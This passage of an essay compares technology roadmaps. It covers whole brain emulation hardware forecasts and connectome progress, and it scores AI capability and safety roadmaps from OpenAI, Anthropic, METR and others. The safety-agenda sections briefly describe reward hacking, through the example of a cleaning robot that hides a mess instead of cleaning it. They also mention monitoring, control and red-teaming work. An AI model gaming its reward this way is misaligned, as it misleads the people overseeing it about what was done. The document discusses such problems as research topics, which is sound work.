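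At any of these levels, the modeller has to assume that a summary can replace all the detail below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. It holds for computers, so software can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. It fails for turbulent fluids because small eddies change the large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without computing the small ones too.

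Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles, or at what scale. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes matter. If the chemistry inside a synapse behaves like the small eddies, a spiking model would still run but would omit part of what drives the real brain. The modellers could then simulate the next level down, which would require the additional computing power shown in the table. If no level worked, emulation would be infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge.

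### What an emulation needs

The plan calls for three capabilities. *Scanning* means preserving a brain, cutting it up and imaging all of it, which the workshop thought would require a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. *Translation* means turning the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating how strongly each part responds. *Simulation* means running the model with a body and an environment, real or virtual.

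The milestones fall into two phases. In the first, researchers collect test cases where they already know the right answer (ground truth), determine how much detail an emulation needs, and show that they can work out a neuron's function from a scan. This phase ends with an automated pipeline that turns tissue into a working model. In the second phase, they scale the pipeline up from a worm to an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

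Sandberg and Bostrom also sorted the technologies by who would pay for them. The computer and games industries would improve processors and virtual worlds anyway. Research grants would support microscopy and neural modelling, though less reliably. The remaining technologies, including handling thousands of tissue blocks, high-volume scanning and inferring function from images, had hardly any other sponsor. They judged that this last group needed the most support and was the hardest to forecast.

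### How the hardware dates work

Sandberg and Bostrom put dates on the computers but not on the milestones. Their method has three steps:

1. Count the things the model must update.
2. Multiply by the operations per update and the updates per second.
3. Extend the trend in computing power per dollar until the budget covers the result.

For level 5, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumed 10¹⁵ compartments (small sections of neurons), 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10²² FLOPS. The two columns are so far apart because computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

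The results are the earliest dates at which a project could afford the hardware. They are not forecasts of emulation, which also needs a scan and a model to run. Sandberg and Bostrom blur this distinction when they conclude that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

The table also contains two slips. It gives 10¹⁸ for level 4, but the stated inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10¹⁹. The second slip appears when Sandberg and Bostrom raise the budget to $1 billion and advise subtracting 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 from the supercomputer dates. This moves level 4 to about 2023 and 2008 respectively, but the fastest computer in 2008 was about a thousand times too slow. The supercomputer column actually fits a machine costing $100 million. Their own price formula gives about 2026 for $1 million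 and 2015 for $1 billion.

### Checking the dates against real machines

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOPS in the official rankings. In May 2022 it reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, under a contract worth more than $600 million. For that speed and price, the commodity formula gives 2025 and the supercomputer formula gives 2016, so Frontier arrived about three years before the cautious estimate and six years after the optimistic one. Adjusting for inflation changes either gap by at most a year. This is a good result for a 14-year forecast, especially since clock frequencies had already stopped rising and most of the growth had to come from using more processors at once.

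*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., web edition) estimates that a spiking human brain requires about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, which matches the corrected product. By that estimate, Frontier had a tenth of the necessary speed.

A machine built from AI chips would not cost much less than Frontier. Nvidia's H100, also from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1,000 of them would reach 10¹⁸ for perhaps $30 million. But the chip is that fast only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. Neurons connect sparsely and fire irregularly, so a simulation would rely mostly on the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits, which are about 15 times slower. The project would then need 15,000 chips, at a cost of around $450 million.

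A mouse brain gives a cleaner test of the hardware forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom's commodity trend implies that $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a spiking model of a mouse brain by about 2023. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, estimates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simplest version needs about 20 GPUs, or roughly $600,000 at H100 prices. The hardware forecast was right, but nobody has the wiring diagram of a mouse brain needed for the simulation.

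### Progress on the milestones

| Milestone from 2008 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth test cases | Partly met: shared benchmarks exist, but few datasets join wiring and activity from the same animal |
| The necessary level of detail | Unknown |
| Working out function from a scan | Unsolved |
| Complete inventory of a nervous system | Wiring only, for worm and fly |
| Automated pipeline | Partly met: people still correct the tracing |
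| Simulation of a whole organism | Partly met: worm models show basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Partial emulation | Close: models built on real wiring predict activity in parts of the fly and zebrafish brain |
| Emulated worm, insect, mouse or human | Not met |

Mapping has advanced the most. In 2008 the only complete connectome was that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete connectomes now exist for male and female fruit flies, and estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. In mice, researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2 percent of the brain, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

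Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's central nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reported that the map challenges the idea that control of behaviour is centralised. This bears on another of the 2008 assumptions, that an emulation needs the brain and only some parts of the body. In September, Google Research published *A connectomics milestone*, on the complete male fly brain. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the full map has more than 166,000 neurons.

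The $100 figure does not apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more branched. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per mouse neuron, or $70 billion for a whole brain. A $1 billion project would need to bring the total cost down to around $10 per neuron. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $12.50 per neuron, so a total of $10 is no longer far-fetched.

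Recording living brains has gone less well. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single neurons and single spikes. The best attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish brain and half the neurons of a worm, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes.

### Why data became the limit

The worm emulation is unfinished because researchers lack the right values to put into the equations, not because computers are too slow. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. But even one simple model neuron has hundreds of adjustable parameters. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long their signals take or how each cell responds.

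Researchers can estimate these values by recording neurons at work, but not yet at the necessary scale. Optical methods can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would require 14 billion, or 700 times as many. Microscopists can spend years imaging dead tissue, but neural activity has to be recorded as it happens, and light does not reach far into a living brain. For large brains, researchers will therefore probably have to infer function from structure, which is one of the unsolved milestones from 2008.

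The largest brain simulation so far shows that computing speed achieves little without data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on 14,000 GPUs. With no human connectome available, the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan that could not resolve single cells. The model ran 120 times slower than real time, mainly because the GPUs spent their time waiting for messages from one another. The remaining hardware problem is therefore more about memory and communication than arithmetic.

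The need for recordings also affects which animals researchers choose. *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that a leading brain research centre began shifting from fruit flies to a tiny transparent fish called *Danionella* in 2026. *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe* (Bahramani, 2026) explains that the fish appeals to researchers because no bone forms above its brain, so a microscope can image single cells throughout an adult brain without surgery. In zebrafish, the skull hardens as the animal matures.

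Schons argues that the most valuable datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

### Has anyone emulated a fly?

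In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim. One way to judge it is by the minimum criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, which require an emulation to include nearly all the brain's neurons, use an accurate connectome, represent different cell types, use at least simple spiking neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes.

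Eon's fly meets most of these. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it has about 140,000 spiking neurons, wired to match a real connectome. The Decoder gives a figure of 125,000, which would be just under 90 percent of the brain. The fly does worst on cell types. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the underlying brain model gives every neuron the same threshold, time constant and other properties, so the neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others.

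The criteria do not measure how faithful a model is, so meeting them would only make the fly a candidate. More than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the fly's brain to its body, and Eon chose by hand how a few of them would steer it. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The virtual eyes have little effect on the fly's behavior. The fly also largely lacks learning, which the 2008 milestone for an invertebrate requires, so it does not reach that milestone.

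A control experiment further weakens the walking as evidence that the brain model is right. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the same kind of virtual fly body, with a trained network in between. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that this body walked too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy. Mineault was blunter in September: "we have not uploaded flies". A convincing test would have to use behaviour that disappears when the model's wiring is scrambled.

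### What the roadmap got right and what it left out

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the analysis of who would pay for the research has held up best. It listed high-volume scanning and inferring function from images as neglected areas, and both still hold the field back. Cell tracing improved quickly once a company with a commercial interest in AI took it up. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that AI might overtake emulation and remove much of the reason for it.

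They were wrong about computing power, which they named as one of the two most likely obstacles, along with funding for scanning facilities. The error affects more than the schedule. They had reasoned that if computing were the last piece to arrive, ever larger animal emulations would give society years of warning. If interpretation or neural modelling took longest instead, powerful enough computers would already exist, and progress from simple animals to humans could be sudden. The second case now looks closer to the truth, although the cost of scanning a human brain would still slow progress.

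The document lacks most of what made the ITRS useful as a plan. The milestone chart has no dates for scanning or interpretation, so nobody could say in 2015 whether the work was late. No organisation was responsible for any milestone, and there was no budget. Sandberg and Bostrom called their report a first draft to be updated but, unlike the ITRS editors, set no schedule for revising it. The next comparable assessment came 17 years later, from a different team. The institute that published the original closed in 2024.

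Some of this was unavoidable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation even now, so in 2008 there was hardly an industry to coordinate. But a small field can still maintain a table of targets. A row with biennial targets for the share of an animal's neurons recorded at once might have shown much earlier that recording was falling behind computing.

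### Could emulation arrive in time to matter for AI?

Schons estimates some of the missing dates and costs. With about $100 million of investment, an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, emulation of a mouse brain might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and of a human brain in the late 2040s for tens of billions. However, costs could be ten times higher, and human brain emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later.

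Some people support this research because of AI. They hope a machine built like a human brain would be more likely to share human values, or that copies of trusted people could help oversee AI systems. Schons began with a version of the first hope but is now less sure of it because AI is developing so fast.

Advanced AI could speed up the work, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Schons doubts it would shorten the whole schedule much, because so many steps involve handling tissue and must happen in sequence. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record some essential molecule could not scan the same brain again. It would therefore want to practise on many mice first.

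The plan to copy trusted people has further problems. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them generic humans rather than copies of specific people. Schons also estimates that even a simple human model needs 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per GPU. On these figures, emulation could help with the arrival of advanced AI only if AI progress stalled, or governments held it back, until about the middle of the century.

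## Roadmaps for AI capability and AI safety

AI researchers have published many roadmaps, but few would count as roadmaps in the chip industry. Most list research topics, or rank stages of ability without expected dates. Only a handful specify a result, a date and the organisation responsible for it.

### Research roadmaps

In October 2009 researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draft a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the broad abilities of a person. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) describes the result. The group had no agreed starting point or destination, so it borrowed both from child development. Its chart runs from infancy to adulthood and includes six test settings: learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, working through a school reading course, retelling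 stories and scenes, joining a high school class, and making coffee in a stranger's house. The chart ends with a machine that could do most paid jobs.

The chart has no dates. Adams and colleagues also declined to turn it into a competition, partly because ordering the tasks would have put off researchers whose approach started elsewhere. They instead offered a rough rule for progress, under which doing well in 25 percent of the areas of competence, across several settings, would be interesting, 50 percent would be very substantial progress, and 90 percent would be almost there. The rule treats all areas as equally hard, but some have proved harder than others. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam when no robot could reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

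*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed an order for teaching a program. The program would start in a simulated "kindergarten" made entirely of text, where a scripted teacher would reward it for repeating characters, then for issuing commands that moved it around a grid, and then for carrying out orders such as finding an apple. It would also learn to ask for directions. After this training, it would move on to reading ordinary text, using the internet and working with people.

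Developers of large language models took these steps in nearly the opposite order. They first trained models on huge amounts of internet text, then used human ratings to teach them to follow instructions, and then gave them tools. Mikolov and colleagues correctly anticipated much of the result, including language as the general interface, rewards from users, and programming by plain request. But they were wrong about the architecture, since they wanted a network that added new units as it learned and doubted that a very large model of fixed size would develop useful structure by itself. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) criticized the roadmap for lacking concrete suggestions for some critical elements. More detail might have made the roadmap worse, since a laboratory that followed it closely would have spent its money on simulated teaching environments.

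### Scoring the 20-year roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) is easier to score because it has dates. It sets goals for 2040, with milestones after 5, 10 and 15 years, which fall in 2024, 2029 and 2034 if counted from its publication in August 2019.

| Milestone | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an extended conversation on one topic | 2024 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 21 months early |
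| Model the emotions of characters in a short story | 2029 | Chat models could discuss these by 2023 | about six years early |
| Change topic, and return to earlier conversations | 2034 | ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats from April 2025 | about nine years early |
| Understand a long sequence of events, such as a film | 2034 | Google's Gemini 1.5 answered questions about a 44-minute silent film in February 2024 | about ten years early, if a short film counts |
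| Preserve privacy in systems that use voice and vision | 2024 | In March 2025 Amazon withdrew the option to keep some Echo voice recordings off its servers | missed |
| At least 20 percent of maintenance and extension happens through use, not engineering | 2024 | No agreed way to count it | cannot be scored |

The planners were far too cautious about language and too hopeful about privacy, which depended on what companies chose to do with data. Nobody defined a unit of maintenance for their maintenance milestone, although its number (rising to 80 percent in 2029) makes it look like the most precise one.

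Several scores also depend on whether the method counts. Gil and Selman expected that by 2029 systems would read scientific papers with the help of causal models at the level of high school science. Language models can now analyse papers without a library of such models, so the milestone would count as met early if judged by outcome but unmet if judged by its wording. The film milestone has the same problem, because it specifies understanding "through analogy and abduction" (reasoning to the best explanation). A roadmap writer can avoid the dispute by specifying what a system must do but not how.

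Gil and Selman also misjudged who would make the progress. They argued that without answers to foundational questions, industry would produce only limited innovations, and they proposed national research centres, each with about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students, funded for a decade. In 2020 the National Science Foundation began funding AI institutes at about $20 million each over five years, which would come to only $20,000 a year for each of the 200 engineers in a proposed centre. Companies supplied the computing power instead and produced most of the leading models.

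### Levels without dates

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (outperforms all humans), with levels 2, 3 and 4 matching the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Generality is either narrow or general. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, is a narrow level 4 system. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces this grid.

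Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-step scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and AI that can do the work of an organisation.

Scales like these help people talk about progress, but suppliers cannot plan with them. For example, a firm that needs 18 months to build a secure site for testing dangerous models cannot work out when to start building, or what the site must handle, from knowing that "innovators" come after "agents". The entry "0.25 µm, 1998" in the 1992 chip roadmap gave toolmakers both a technical target and a date. Percentile scales have a similar problem, because a model may beat 95 percent of programmers but 40 percent of project managers, so its level depends on the weight given to each task. Even in 2024, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* found it hard to say which stage current models had reached.

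Two later papers have tried to add tests, though neither gives suppliers a date to work toward. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) acknowledges a lack of empirical grounding and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities against which to measure AI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for each level. To count as "self-improving", for example, a system must keep raising its capability per unit of resources for seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with records that an auditor can check. Publishing the thresholds makes it harder to declare success after the fact, although the scale lets each domain tighten them over time.

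### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI said on a livestream that it was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information gave the second date as March 2028 and described both as predictions. OpenAI later called the intern-level assistant a goal, so even this short roadmap mixed targets with forecasts.

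OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the intern goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, a more detailed account of the same work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the November account found that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

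Whether the goal was met depends on how much help an intern may have. The definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, so a few multi-day tasks completed with guidance would satisfy it. OpenAI's September figures fit that reading, since researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the intern had to finish most tasks alone, the November figure shows that it fell just short on half-day tasks, and it was probably much further off on multi-day ones. The data may also overstate the agents' performance, because in September an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

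The March 2028 target has the same weakness. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Outsiders could score the target if it required, for example, that agents complete 80 percent of week-long tasks without intervention. The tasks would be drawn at random from researchers' real requests, and the results would be checked independently.

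### Safety agendas

In 2015 Mikolov and colleagues thought it premature to discuss whether AI would be friendly. That year Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for work on the economic, legal and ethical effects of AI, and on four technical problems: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people want, keeping attackers out, and retaining the ability to correct a system after it has gone wrong.

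*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, narrowed the technical part to five problems and suggested experiments for each. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects) or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). The robot also needs to learn from limited human feedback, experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and notice when a factory floor differs from the offices where it trained.

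*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after they are built. It also identifies subjects where rival companies and countries have reason to cooperate, which makes it the closest of these agendas to the chip industry's list of shared needs.

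None of the three sets deadlines or makes anyone responsible for a result. They have still been useful because students and funders can pick problems from them. Reward hacking remains a problem ten years after *Concrete Problems*, but without a deadline, nobody can say whether a solution is overdue.

*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, orders safety work by model capability instead of by date. Most of the work falls in the first stage, which is for preparation before AI becomes transformative. This ordering still holds if capabilities arrive earlier or later than forecast. Teams still need to estimate dates, though, because safety measures take time to build. If a monitoring system takes two years to build and work starts only when the models that require it arrive, the system will be two years late.

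### Safety plans with deadlines

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment project, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The project had a result to achieve, a deadline, named leaders and a budget, which is most of what a roadmap entry needs. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The four years would have ended in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI now hopes to have an automated researcher.

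Anthropic has published more modest goals. It introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) in February alongside *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its policy for managing severe risks, and kept the roadmap as a section of Version 3.4 in July. The company keeps a log of changes and an archive of old goals. One goal in *Previous goals* (2026) was world-class internal red-teaming, in which staff attack the company's own safeguards. Anthropic set this goal on 19 February with a target of 1 January 2027 and marked it complete on 6 October 2026, 87 days early. One of the company's risk reports also reviews progress against the roadmap, which the 2008 brain emulation roadmap never had.

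These goals are easier to meet than superalignment was, and Anthropic decides when it has met them. It marked a goal to launch "moonshot" research projects as complete once it had chosen two and begun work, which shows effort but no result. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening goals simply because it cannot carry them out, but it keeps the right to change them. Only staff, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company see the unredacted version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trust. The archive provides some protection because outsiders can compare a new goal with the one it replaced.

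The company's aim for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a move away from fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This approach could still meet the 2027 aim, since detecting problems does not require a complete explanation, but the 18-month period runs to June 2028, past the target date.

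### Does AI have a measure everyone can use?

Chip makers could plan together partly because they shared physical measures such as feature size. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

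At that pace, the ten doublings that the 1994 chip roadmap spread over 15 years would take three years. That pace also makes tests expensive to maintain, because horizons would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a test builder wants 50 tasks of that length and pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one, to provide a human time for comparison. The experts alone would cost about $4 million, and the tasks would take months to run while the models kept improving.

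The measure also depends on the tasks used. OpenAI's 46 percent implies a half-success horizon of about two to four hours on its researchers' own requests, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. The two horizons are not strictly comparable, because METR used tasks with checkable answers and OpenAI used requests from daily work. A planner who put "27 hours" in a table would therefore have to specify the kind of task, just as the chip planners had to specify whose half-pitch they were counting.

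ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, shows how quickly a test can become obsolete. It resembles the 2009 video-game milestone but uses much simpler games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A roadmap could specify which setup counts, but a test on which scores rise from under 1 percent to at least 70 percent in eight months is no use for a 15-year plan.

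### Secrecy, competition law and the race objection

In its September report, OpenAI called for shared standards for tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and said the law should require companies to publish their progress. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it also urged leading laboratories to agree on safety principles and share safety research. These proposals cover parts of an ITRS-like roadmap, but they lack a joint timetable with named gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could host such a roadmap. All four companies are American, so the roadmap would start with the same national bias as the 1992 chip workshop.

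Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to roadmapping for AI than it was for chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A chip maker could publish the line width it needed without revealing its manufacturing process, but in AI research, evidence about what is working may reveal much of the method.

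Competition law permits some joint planning. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and limits damages for ventures that notify the authorities. It does not protect companies that exchange prices, costs or sales figures beyond what the research needs. ITRS editions carried a notice that they were for technology assessment only and took no account of commercial considerations. AI companies could probably share test methods or lists of missing safeguards on similar terms. An agreement to delay a product until a set date would be legally riskier because it restricts supply, as cartels do. A government that wanted such a delay could require it by law, so the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

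Critics can also object that shared capability targets would speed up a race. The chip record gives this objection some support, since generations arrived every two years when the 1994 plan allowed three. The objection is weakened somewhat because the laboratories already publish their own targets, so a common table would add less. But a date endorsed by every leading company would still be harder to ignore than one company's date, which rivals can dismiss as marketing.

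A better reply is to limit the roadmap to safeguards, such as monitoring, security and tests, where faster progress is welcome. Planners would still need to know roughly what models will be able to do and when, but they could take that forecast from outside evaluators and label it as such, so no company would have to adopt it as a target.

Some researchers would go further and use joint planning to slow AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its work. According to OpenAI's own records, it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 after early signs that they might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power allocated to those models for reinforcement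 learning (training by reward) fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A pause that covers only named models may therefore do little to slow research as a whole.
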